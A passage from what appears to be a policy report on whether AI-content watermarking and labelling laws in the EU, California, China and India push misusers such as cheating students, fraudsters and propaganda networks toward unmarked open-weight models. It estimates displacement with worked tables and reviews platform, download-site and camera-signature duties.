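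In this model, disclosure rules always increase transparency and reduce creators' total profit, but creators have no way to switch to a tool that the platform can't detect. If such a tool existed and doubled the cost of using AI from 0.1 to 0.2, a creator who switched would keep 0.5, and 86% of creators would switch despite the penalty for getting caught. If the tool cost more than 0.5, nobody would use it. The share who switch therefore depends heavily on the cost of switching, which nobody has measured for people who deceive.

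### The closest measurement

In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalised publishing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimates how these two events affected posting on three other sites. It predicts how each site's deepfake section would have grown without the two events, based on the site's other pornographic sections, and compares that with the actual number of posts over the next 23 weeks.

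One site had 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and 111 more new or returning contributors. A second site's section for AI-generated content had 103 more posts a week. A request board on 4chan had 3,294 more, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts there asked for sexual fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity elsewhere.

The study's figures don't give the share that moved. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week, and the first site alone gained over five times that. Most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from better tools and new users. The first site's growth also began in March, before either event. The study is still good evidence that few people in these communities gave up, which suggests a low $q$ for sexual deepfakes.

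They also cite a study of two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed, and within months advertisements and visits rose on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| $c$, misuse on marked models | Surveys for coursework; judgement from partial evidence for fraud and propaganda |
| $v$, marks that somebody reads | Tests of images on social networks; guesses for text and phone calls |
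| How the people who neither keep nor remove the mark divide between $s$ and $q$ | Piracy studies |
| $k$ and $r$, leaving and removing the mark | Guesses, with a little interview evidence |
| $e$, harm averted by reading a mark | Guesses, guided by experiments on belief |
| $h$, extra harm after switching | Guesses |

Piracy studies can suggest how many people move to a substitute when a restriction drives them away. The share of lost visits that moved to other pirate sites ranged from about a fifth for The Pirate Bay to about two-thirds for kino.to. In the worked example, 60% of the misusers who neither keep the mark nor remove it switch to unmarked models. That is near the top of the piracy range. Misusers with no lawful alternative probably switch more often than pirates did.

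Piracy studies don't measure how many misusers ignore a mark. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including influencers and political consultants. They expect that many creators would keep a visible mark if their tool added one by default. Some of the Indian creators deliberately made their AI use obvious to avoid legal trouble. Music sales also suggest that people will accept marks. When Apple stopped locking its songs, it kept the buyer's details in every file, and *Position* credits the store's success to cheap songs and easy purchases. Fraudsters have more to hide than these creators and music buyers, so they may be less willing to accept a mark.

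One guide to $e$ is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw text labelled as AI-generated. The label made the text seem less accurate but had little other effect. A mark that only produces such a label probably averts a small part of the harm.

### Three kinds of misuser

The table applies the formulas to a student who hands in AI text as their own, a commercial fraud operation and a state-backed propaganda network. Ranges are in brackets. All three cases assume that the models involved follow the EU rule.

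| | Student | Fraud operation | Propaganda network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $c$ | 0.90 (0.85–0.97) | 0.70 (0.50–0.90) | 0.60 (0.40–0.85) |
| $k$ | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| $r$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| $s$ | 0.05 (0.02–0.15) | 0.12 (0.03–0.30) | 0.15 (0.03–0.40) |
| $q$ | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| $v$ | 0.10 (0.02–0.40) | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) | 0.03 (0–0.10) |
| $e$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $h$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
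| **Share of all misuse that moves** | 4.5% (2–15%) | 8.4% (2–27%) | 9% (1–34%) |
| **Unmarked models' share, before and after** | 10% → 16% | 30% → 39% | 40% → 50% |
| **Remaining misuse with a mark that somebody reads** | 5.9% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| **Rule helps if $h$ is below** | 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The low end of each range for the share that moves uses the lowest $c$ and the lowest $s$, and the high end uses the highest of both, so values near either end are unlikely.

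### The student

Most students who cheat with AI have little reason to leave the tool they know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and many probably also lack the skill or incentive to set one up at home. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* notes that a dedicated cheat could use a service outside the EU's reach or an open-weight model. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked. That figure is too high an estimate of $s$, because the survey covered honest users and moving to another closed service is much easier than running a model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) concluded from the survey that a determined cheat could always find a vendor that does not watermark. That argument is weaker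 in the EU now that the rules require the main chatbots to mark their text.

Removal is more common, partly because students reword drafts anyway. $v$ would be about 0.1 if universities checked about one essay in six and the detector caught 57% of marked essays, the rate in the test of SynthID-Text on 400-token passages. The result depends most on $q$. With $q$ at 0.10, the harm from students who were using marked models falls by about 12%, but with $q$ at 0.02 and $k$ correspondingly higher, it falls by 5%.

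This is the best case for the rule and also the one where ordinary users bear the largest burden. Suppose that, of 10,000 essays, 2,000 break the rules on AI and another 2,000 contain AI translation or rewriting that the course allows. Honest students have no reason to remove a mark, so the university would detect marks in about 180 of their essays, compared with 108 of the cheats'. It would also wrongly flag about 10 of the essays written without AI. The detector can't tell allowed use from cheating, so the university has to ask each flagged student what they did, which limits $e$.

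### The fraud operation

Most fraudsters can ignore the mark because their victims can't read it. If one item in ten is an image posted to a social network, and the networks label half of those images, $v$ is 0.05. The networks' tools for creators to label their own AI content add little, because a fraudster will not use them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that eight of the 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI content offer such tools. Daepp and colleagues add that scammers are already committing a crime, so using AI adds no legal risk. Signs of fakery can even help them by putting off sceptical people who would have wasted their time.

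With the central values, the harm from fraudsters who were using marked models falls by 1.3%. It falls by 4% with $s$ at 0.03 and rises by 5% with $s$ at 0.30, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the rule helps. Ordinary users' output is marked either way, though the visible downside for them so far is small, since Claude's usage did not fall noticeably after Anthropic's announcement.

Fraudsters may care more about being identified. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that people made fewer voice clones with ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of $1 a month, because paying tied each user to a payment account. This is the fact-checkers' impression, not a count, and the interviews do not show whether those users gave up or switched to another tool. The fee also made honest customers pay and give up their anonymity.

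The estimate is different for deepfake businesses. Closed models produced perhaps 5–30% of sexual deepfakes before the rule. If $c$ is 0.15, then even if half of those misusers switched, only 7.5% of the misuse would move. At a plausible $s$ of 0.1, 1.5% would move. The victim suffers whether or not the image carries a mark, so $e$ is also low. In the few weeks when Grok was producing most such images, $c$ may have been above 0.8, in which case an $s$ of 0.1 would have moved more than 8%.

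### The propaganda network

A state-backed network has the staff to switch to unmarked open-weight models and little reason to give up misuse instead. Daepp and colleagues found that fear of legal trouble and of damage to their reputations restrained influencers and political campaigns, but saw no sign of either fear in state actors. The technologists they interviewed got around models' refusals by running open-source models on their own machines, and so made software that less skilled people could use.

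The networks still using closed models may be slow to move. CopyCop left before any marking duty existed, and the networks that stayed had accepted the risk of being logged and banned. The mark adds little to that risk, and Claude's text watermark does not identify the account. This is why $s$ is only 0.15 in the table, even though the networks have the resources to move.

A careful operator who removes a text mark can't easily tell whether the removal worked. Anthropic restricts its text detector, and Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, found that a published test for watermarks that needs no key never detected Claude's in ten initial set-ups, though it did detect a watermark in a model on his own computer. His experiments suggest one way the test can miss a watermark. Watermarking software often skips contexts it has already seen, and if it counts the prompt among them,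 it doesn't mark the text that the test checks. The result also means that journalists without Anthropic's detector can't rely on this test to check a propaganda article, which keeps $v$ low.

With the central values, the rule increases the harm from networks that were using marked models by about 5%. At the low end of $s$ it reduces that harm by 1%, and at the high end increases it by 18%. The estimate assumes that a network that switches also escapes monitoring. An operator outside the EU may instead be able to move to ChatGPT, which marks text only in the EU. OpenAI could still see and ban the account, so $h$ would be close to zero in that case.

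For ordinary users this is the worst exchange of the three. Honest translators get marked text, and hardly anyone reads the propagandists' marks.

### Which input matters most

The next table uses the worked example, with $h$ at 0.5, and changes one input at a time. When $s$, $q$ or $r$ changes, $k$ changes to offset it. With the starting values, the rule cuts the harm from misusers of marked models by 5.5%.

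| Input | Low value | Change in harm | High value | Change in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h$ | 0 | −13.0% | 1.5 | +9.5% |
| $s$ | 0.03 | −12.2% | 0.40 | +8.5% |
| $q$ | 0 | +3.9% | 0.20 | −14.9% |
| $e$ | 0.05 | −3.3% | 0.5 | −10.0% |
| $v$ | 0.05 | −3.0% | 0.6 | −8.5% |
| $r$ | 0.05 | −6.7% | 0.5 | −4.0% |

The extra harm after switching, $h$, has the widest effect, with $s$ close behind, but their order means little because both ranges are guesses. For the amount of misuse that moves, $s$ matters most. Varying $s$ across its range changes the estimate from 2% to 24%, while varying $c$ across its range for propaganda changes it only from 6% to 13%. Better detectors have less effect than one might expect, even when $v$ doubles to 0.6.

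Changing one input at a time also ignores how the inputs affect each other. If nobody reads marks, misusers have little reason to switch, so a low $v$ should go with a low $s$. Susser and colleagues expect misusers to strip marks more often where platforms use them to ban content than where platforms use them only to measure how much content is synthetic. So a platform that raised $e$ by deleting marked posts would raise $r$ and $s$ as well. A platform that only counted marked posts would provoke less evasion, but it would also prevent less harm from each post.

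The formulas also leave out the effect of labels on unlabelled content. In the worked example, 85 of the 94 remaining items carry no mark that anyone reads. If labels on the other 9 made those 85 just 4% more convincing, and so 4% more harmful, the whole benefit would disappear. In the fake-news experiment, people were about a fifth more willing to share false headlines without a warning, but most false headlines there carried one. The evidence is also mixed, since Wu and colleagues cite a study of labels modelled on nutrition panels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility.

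## Extending marking duties to open-weight models and download sites

Misusers can switch only if they find a suitable model that adds no mark, so the most direct way to reduce displacement is to make such models scarcer. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed that developers build marks into the weights they release, but the proposal was later withdrawn. California will instead regulate download sites, which from 1 January 2027 may not knowingly offer generative systems that lack the marks its law requires.

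### How marks in the weights left the EU's Code

In December 2025, independent experts published the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025). Under it, signatories who supply models to other companies "will implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". According to the law firm Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), developers of open-weight models were to encode the marks in the weights during training. This was meant to help companies that build on those models, since an app developer who starts from a marked model does not have to add a marking step and so cannot forget it.

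The second draft, of March 2026, only "encouraged" model developers to do this. Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) says this change left more work to companies that build systems, because they could no longer assume a model came with a watermark. Cooley thought commercial contracts might still require one. The final text of June 2026 kept the weaker word, which Bontcheva and colleagues define as recommended but voluntary. They also encourage developers to make a watermark easy to add when the model runs, and to supply a detector before releasing the model. Open-source signatories need only ask users, in the documentation, not to tamper with metadata.

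Maris (2026), in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, questioned whether requiring open-source models to implement marking was feasible. Maris is an EU policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Maris thought it was enough for a duty to arise only when somebody places a model on the market. The comment answered a call in May for views on the European Commission's guidelines, after the Code's second draft had already dropped the requirement. It shows the Open Source Initiative's position, but not why the drafters made that change.

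There were good reasons for the change. Article 50(2) puts the duty on providers of systems, and the Commission's guidelines exempt suppliers of components, so compulsory marks in bare weights would have gone further than the Act. Marks in weights also fade when users train the model further. But under the stronger wording, people who used a downloaded model unchanged would have produced marked output without doing anything. The Code applies only to its signatories, so other developers could still have released unmarked weights.

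### California's rule for download sites

Under a one-sentence rule in AB 853, a bill that amended the California AI Transparency Act in October 2025, a download site "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the section of the act that requires hidden marks. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

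The act's definition of a download site covers any website or app that offers a generative AI system's code or weights for download "by a resident of the state", whether or not it charges. The wording is ungrammatical, and a defence lawyer could argue that it covers only sites where a Californian offers the download. The more natural reading is that a Californian does the downloading, which would include almost every download site that does not block users in California. The definition sets no minimum size, so a university site that offers a model for download counts however few people use it, whereas the act applies to a social network only if it has more than two million monthly users.

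California widened its marking duty in 2026. When the act took effect on 2 August, only systems with more than a million monthly users had to mark their output. *Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a post on the software blog The Build, estimated that this covered perhaps a dozen companies. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and took effect at once, removed the threshold. Anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California must now mark its images, video and audio as far as technically feasible. According to a Senate analysis published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), the change was meant to reach people who download and modify open-source systems.

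The Build points out that the two bills together go much further than AB 853 did alone. A download site that would have had to consider a dozen companies' models now risks a penalty for knowingly hosting any unmarked model. Text remains outside the marking duty, but the rule for download sites, read literally, would still ban a text-only model because it places no disclosures. A court would more likely ask only for the disclosures the act requires, in which case open-weight language models could stay online.

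Before passing AB 853, legislators added the word "knowingly" and dropped a ban on tools made primarily for removing marks, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025).

The act does not define the word or tell download sites to test what they host. A site probably does not know that a model's output is unmarked just from storing the file, but it probably does know if the uploader's description says so or somebody sends it test results. A site that tests nothing may therefore face less legal risk than one that tests everything and leaves a few failures online. The Build warns that a site's internal processes will be the evidence of what it knew, and that somebody else will interpret them.

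The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue a download site for the same $5,000 per violation that providers face, plus legal fees. But the clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention download sites, so one unmarked model left online for a year might cost the site only $5,000. Penalties could still add up across many models, to about $172 million if each of the 34,439 celebrity image models that Hawkins and colleagues found on one site were unmarked and counted as a violation.

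### Whether released weights can comply

The Build argues that no released model can meet the act's requirement for marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", because users can edit the marking step of a downloaded model. If so, either the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" exempt open-weight models entirely, or publishing them in California is now illegal.

An intermediate reading of the marking duty would require developers to supply a marking step that works by default, as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs do with some of their image models. Developers cannot stop users from deleting that step.

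| How a court might read the act | What a download site could offer | Likely effect on misusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking released weights is not feasible, so there is no duty | Everything | None |
| Developers must supply marking that works by default | Models packaged with marking code | Casual users' output carries a mark, and others edit the code |
| Marks must resist removal by the user | Almost no image, video or audio models | They look for other sites or use old copies |

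Even the middle reading would require changes to popular models, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in the output of the five most-downloaded open-weight image models before the duty began. Uncertainty about what the act means could last for some time, because only a court can settle it, and Congress could override the state's rule before a court rules.

### Revoking the licences of people who remove marks

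California's older method of controlling released models was to require providers to revoke, within 96 hours, the licence of anyone they knew had disabled marking. The licensee then had to stop using the system (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs had jointly asked legislators in June to change this. GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that developers can build on each other's work without fear of losing access. The coalition also said that anyone who modifies and deploys a system already has their own duty under the act. It recommended the EU Code's approach of putting a notice in the documentation.

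Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, disputed this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn made three points:

- The AI systems in wide use are not open source, because they run on company servers with secret code.
- Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, which could include a marking requirement.
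- The GPL, the best-known licence that requires modified versions to stay open, already ends for anyone who breaks its terms.

The point about company servers applies to ChatGPT but not to image models that people download and run themselves. Adding licence terms could work for future releases, but would not change the licence on copies people already have.

The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) agreed with Kühn and asked legislators to keep the termination duty. It argued that a provider's compliance protects nobody once a licensee has removed the marking. It also feared that if only some AI content is marked, the public will come to see marks as unreliable.

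Legislators amended SB 1000 on 21 August, four days after WITNESS wrote. The process in the final law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

1. A provider that licenses its system tells the licensee about the act's requirements.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
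3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and offering the system, and must report which it did.
4. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider informs the Attorney General.

Providers don't have to look for violations. The coalition got most of what it wanted, since a developer can now send a notice instead of revoking an irrevocable licence. WITNESS kept a weaker way to act against licensees who strip out marks. The process could work against an app company with a known address, but it will do little about a fraudster, who can download open weights without giving a name and would ignore a notice.

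### What would happen if sites removed unmarked models

If only Hugging Face removed unmarked image models, the closest piracy parallel would be Britain's 2012 block on The Pirate Bay, which led to no lasting rise in legal viewing. Any other site can host the same file, and users can check that the copy is identical to the original. Alibaba, which makes some of the best open-weight image models, runs its own download site in China, ModelScope.

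California acting alone might achieve even less. The Build predicts that sites would respond with automatic filters, a rule requiring uploaders to attest that their models comply, or a block on visitors from California. Californians could get around a block with a VPN, as some heavy users of The Pirate Bay apparently did, and the block would not affect scammers elsewhere. The state would have more influence if sites found it easier to apply one policy everywhere, which is plausible for an attestation rule but unlikely for mass removal.

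If most large sites removed the models for everyone, the better comparison would be Britain's later blocks on 19 and 53 sites, after which visits to paid services rose by 7–12%. But obstacles to downloading would deter far fewer misusers than pirates. A pirate needs a new download for every film, while a misuser needs to download a model only once. Customers of nudify websites never visit a download site, because the operator already has a copy of the model.

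The other weakness is that removing old models from download sites would not delete the millions of copies that people have already downloaded. AB 853's rule for these sites covers old models as well as new ones, whereas the law requires marking features only in cameras first produced for sale in the state from 2028.

The rule could do more about new models, because nobody has a copy of them yet. It also gives California some influence over developers abroad. A Chinese company with no American office can ignore a duty on developers, but Hugging Face, an American company, cannot safely host that company's image model once it knows the output is unmarked. A developer who wants American users would then have a reason to add marking code, which would at least mark the output of people who don't remove it.

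The rule would probably have little effect on displacement, mainly because it leaves out text. It would not affect students' essays or propaganda articles. For fraud, suppose a third of the items are images, video or audio and the rule halves switching for those, which is generous. The central estimate of the share of fraud that moves would then fall from 8.4% to 7.0%.

### The cost to researchers and small developers

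SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, justified removing the user threshold by saying that marking costs little compared with developing a model, according to CalMatters. That is true for a company that trains a model from scratch, but much less true for a hobbyist who adapts Stable Diffusion in an evening and posts the new model. The hobbyist now appears to have to add a hidden mark and provide a free tool for checking it, although SB 1000 lets small developers link to somebody else's tool.

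Because the mark must also name the provider, a hobbyist's name could end up in images that strangers make with the model, including abusive ones. Signing metadata on users' own computers is also a problem, because the private key cannot stay secret there. The EU's Code makes allowance for this problem, whereas California's act has only its general feasibility clause.

The act exempts video games and, until 2029, assistive technology for people with disabilities, but it has no exemption for researchers. A researcher who wants to share an unmarked image model so that others can repeat an experiment would have to rely on the feasibility clause or distribute the model privately.

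Attestation would burden honest developers most. Someone who admits that a model adds no mark would lose their page, while someone who falsely claims that it does would keep theirs until a person tested the model and complained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) listed no opponents of the bill in June, but hobbyists rarely register positions on legislation, so the list is weak evidence of how many would object.

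### Putting the duty on hosted services

The alternative is to leave published weights alone and enforce marking on the services that run them, whose customers cannot switch the mark off. The EU's rule already works this way, but California's is less clear.

| | EU | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer who publishes bare weights | Encouraged to mark | Must mark images, video and audio as far as feasible |
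| Download site | No marking duty | May not knowingly offer unmarked systems from January 2027 |
| Service that runs a model it has modified | Must mark, including text | Must mark images, video and audio |
| Service that runs someone else's model unchanged | Must mark, including text | Unclear |

California's marking duty applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. That might include a website that builds its own app around an unmodified open-weight model, but the website's operator could argue that the model's developer produced the system. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming operators in the law.

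The EU also has a gap, because a host that sells raw access to a model may have no duty to mark the output. A rule could require the host to mark output by default and let only identified business customers turn marking off. Misusers who can write a short script would then lose an easy source of unmarked text, and those who gave a false identity to turn marking off would still be taking a risk.

Enforcement against hosted services is difficult but possible. Small sites often operate from outside the EU and the United States, and new ones can open with the same weights, much as other sites absorbed about two-thirds of kino.to's lost visits. But many rely on large companies that authorities can reach. Most of the nudify sites that Indicator audited, for example, relied on Amazon or Cloudflare. Marks would do little for the victims of nudify sites, since a labelled fake still humiliates the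 person it shows, but pressure on infrastructure companies could also work against services that sell unmarked voice clones or fake photographs.

Requiring hosted services to mark their output would reduce displacement most among people who want an unmarked model but will not install one, a group that probably includes most students. It would also place no duty on researchers and hobbyists who publish weights without running a service. It would not affect a propaganda network with its own servers, such as CopyCop.

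## Duties on platforms, cameras and harmful acts

A propaganda network that runs its own model still has to publish the results where people will see them, usually on a platform it doesn't control. Some rules apply when content is published, or punish the harm itself, so a misuser cannot escape them just by changing models. But these rules have gaps, and two of the gaps make unmarked models more attractive.

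### China's three labels

China has the longest experience with platform duties. Its labelling measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put metadata in the files they generate, including the provider's name or code and an item reference number. They must also add a visible label where the content could confuse the public. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), explains in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that most small and medium-sized sites lack the skill to handle watermarks.

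A platform that receives an upload must check its metadata and then choose between three labels:

- "AI-generated", if the metadata shows that AI made the content;
- "possibly AI-generated", if there is no such metadata but the uploader declares it;
- "suspected AI-generated", if there is neither, but the platform notices a visible label or other traces of AI.

Uploaders must declare AI content whichever tool they used. Someone who makes a fake video at home with an open-weight model breaks the rules by posting it undeclared, even though no provider had to mark it. Of the three labels, only "suspected" can expose such a video against the uploader's wishes.

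The effect of platform duties on switching depends on how well platforms spot unmarked fakes. Suppose a fake image earns a scammer \$100, and a label always ruins the scam. If the platform labels half of marked images, the scammer loses an average of \$50 an image by leaving the mark in place, and switching to an unmarked model avoids the whole loss. If the platform also labels 30% of unmarked fakes, the scammer still loses \$30 an image after switching, so switching saves only \$20. A platform that gets better at reading marks, but no better at spotting unmarked fakes, therefore increases the incentive to switch.

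Chinese platforms have no firm duty to detect AI content accurately. Yu says that, to keep costs down, the rules do not require platforms to detect it at all. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who reviewed the rules' first ten months in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (OCPL, 2026), found no binding standard for accuracy. In June 2026 she still saw many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu). She cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered.

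### What China's enforcement figures measure

According to Yu, by early 2026 the main Chinese AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and the main social platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. The gap between the two numbers is a poor measure of evasion, because most chatbot answers never leave the chat.

The CAC also publishes totals for punished accounts and deleted posts. TechNode (2026) reports the February action in the table below, and Li (2026) and Yicai Global (2026) report two announcements from May. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives the totals for the two-phase campaign, and the state broadcaster's site 央广网 (2026) gives those for November.

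| Action in 2026 | Accounts penalised | Items removed | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 13,421 | 543,000 | Unlabelled AI content that misled the public |
| Early May | 98,000 | Not given | Mainly news without a source; missing AI labels were one violation among several |
| January to mid-May | 68,000 | 520,000 short videos | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify videos |
| AI campaign, first phase from April | 26,000 | 6 million | AI misuse in general |
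| AI campaign, second phase to September | 49,000 | 5.6 million | AI misuse in general |
| November | 3,961 | 47,000 | AI impersonation of public figures |

Only the February action focused on missing labels. The two-phase campaign also covered violent or vulgar content and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), so its totals partly measure ordinary censorship. None of the figures measures how much unlabelled AI content stayed online. OCPL puts daily video uploads in China at over 130 million, so the 543,000 items the CAC removed in February equal less than half a percent of one day's videos.

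Some providers have not complied either. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in April the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI content effectively. The measures also let providers supply content without a visible label to users who ask, if the metadata stays in place and the provider keeps logs for six months. OCPL found that ByteDance's image service Dreamina reserved this option for paying customers. The overseas version of Seedance, ByteDance's video model, adds no visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

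Some evidence suggests that the labels have had an effect. A month after they began, 76% of respondents to an official survey had noticed more labels, and 60% thought they gave a useful warning. The secretariat of the committee that sets the technical standards ran the survey, and it had an interest in the result. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) quotes researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University as saying that the metadata cut the average time needed to trace one piece of fake news from 72 hours to 12. The metadata helps only when the person who made the content leaves it in. Nobody seems to have measured whether people misusing AI in China turned to open-weight models after September 2025. Such a measurement would be the best available test of the displacement claim.

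The "suspected" label harms ordinary users when it is applied to their work by mistake. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day. If 8 million were human work and its software wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would label 80,000 human posts a day as possible AI. The actual error rate is unknown, but OCPL reports many complaints from writers and describes artists who livestream themselves drawing to prove that they did the work. It also suggests that false flags drive people to look for ways around the system, which makes detection harder.

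### California and India

California's platform duty starts on 1 January 2027 and applies only to marks already in the content. AB 853, as published by CalMatters, covers social networks, file-sharing sites and search engines with more than two million monthly users, and messaging services of that size that let a user write to more than 100 people at once. These platforms must look for provenance data, which is information in a file that shows where it came from. They must tell users whether the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect the data. To the extent technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip it. All eight platforms that the Washington Post tested with a Sora video removed its Content Credentials, so the rule should change platforms' practice considerably.

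The duty applies only to data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's own watermark, such as SynthID, probably does not. If so, a platform could lawfully leave a screenshot of a ChatGPT image unlabelled, because only the watermark survives the screenshot.

California's legislators put the duty on platforms because most people see digital content there, according to a bill analysis that LexBlog quotes. Ordinary users only see an extra notice and need not declare anything. But the rule has no equivalent of China's "suspected" label, so a fake from an unmarked model will appear without a notice among AI images that now have one. The experiments on labelling suggest that some viewers will trust the fake more as a result. California's is therefore the platform rule most likely to encourage switching to unmarked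 models.

Edwards is also concerned that platforms might come to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as evidence that a post is deceptive or unlawful. She cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing that found no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark. Filtering would hurt honest users of marked models and give misusers another reason to leave those models.

India combines labelling with rapid removal. Its amended rules took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Bar and Bench (2026), and cover AI-made or AI-altered audio, images and video, but not text. They apply to intermediaries, which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) defines as anyone who receives, stores or sends information on another person's behalf. That includes small sites below California's threshold. Intermediaries must label permitted AI content prominently and, where possible,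 add permanent metadata or an identifier. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that intermediaries have wider duties to detect synthetic content proactively.

The removal deadlines matter more to a misuser with an unmarked model, because they don't depend on a mark. A platform has three hours to take down unlawful content after a valid government or court order, down from 36. For complaints about intimate images, nudity or impersonation, it has two hours (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). A platform that misses the deadlines can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts.

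Such short deadlines leave little time to check whether a complaint is justified. Singh reports fears that platforms will rely on automated systems and delete parody, satire and political commentary along with the fakes, before anyone can object. Smaller platforms will also struggle with the cost. The government has introduced its own detection tools (IANS, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026), and in August it threatened Meta with enforcement over AI-generated content (McConvey, 2026). There seem to be no public totals like China's, so it is hard to tell how often platforms meet the deadlines.

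### Footage that proves itself

Chinese police announced 14 cases of online rumours about businesses in August 2026. In one, a man in Yangzhou had falsely claimed that a company's real video of a drifting car was AI-generated, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A signature from the camera could settle such a dispute, but marks on AI content cannot, because a fake from an unmarked model has no mark and neither does a real video.

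A camera can attach the same kind of signed metadata as an AI provider does. It keeps the private key in a protected chip and signs each picture as the user takes it, along with details such as the time and device model. Editing the picture breaks the signature, unless the editing software records the change and adds its own signature. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras with this feature, and Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo by default.

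California will require manufacturers of phones, cameras and voice recorders to offer a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device and the time, and to switch it on by default. The duty covers devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, and applies only as far as it is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards. LexBlog quotes the bill analysis as saying that enforcement is more feasible because there are few manufacturers. Existing devices will not change, so most footage will carry no such record for several years after 2028.

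That delay matters, because signatures do not expose fakes until nearly all real pictures have them. Suppose 1,000 pictures include 100 fakes from unmarked models, and no fake has a camera signature:

| Real pictures with a signature | Real pictures without one | Share of unsigned pictures that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

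Even when half of all real pictures are signed, about four in five unsigned pictures would still be real, so signing does little at that stage to hinder a misuser with an unmarked model. News agencies and courts benefit much sooner, because they can ask for the signed original of a particular picture.

The 90 or 9 real pictures in the last rows of the table would come disproportionately from people with old phones and from witnesses who turned the feature off for their own safety. Viewers would doubt these pictures more than they do now, and a government accused of violence could point to the missing signature.

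California's record need not name the person who filmed, but the time and device model could help to identify somebody at a small protest. AB 853 also defines a digital signature as a method that identifies the user or entity vouching for the content. It does not treat information in a signature as personal data, and platforms may not knowingly strip the signature. To stay anonymous, a witness whose app signs with a real name would therefore have to remove the signature before uploading, and the video would then look like any unsigned fake. Manufacturers can avoid most of this. The Pixel 10, for example, uses a new key for each picture, so the signatures don't reveal that two pictures came from the same phone.

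Signed images can also be misleading. If someone photographs an AI-generated image on a high-quality screen, the camera will sign the photo. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image from another source. A signature is therefore strong evidence that a picture is authentic, but not proof, and misusers will have more reason to attack the system as people come to rely on it.

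### Bans on removal

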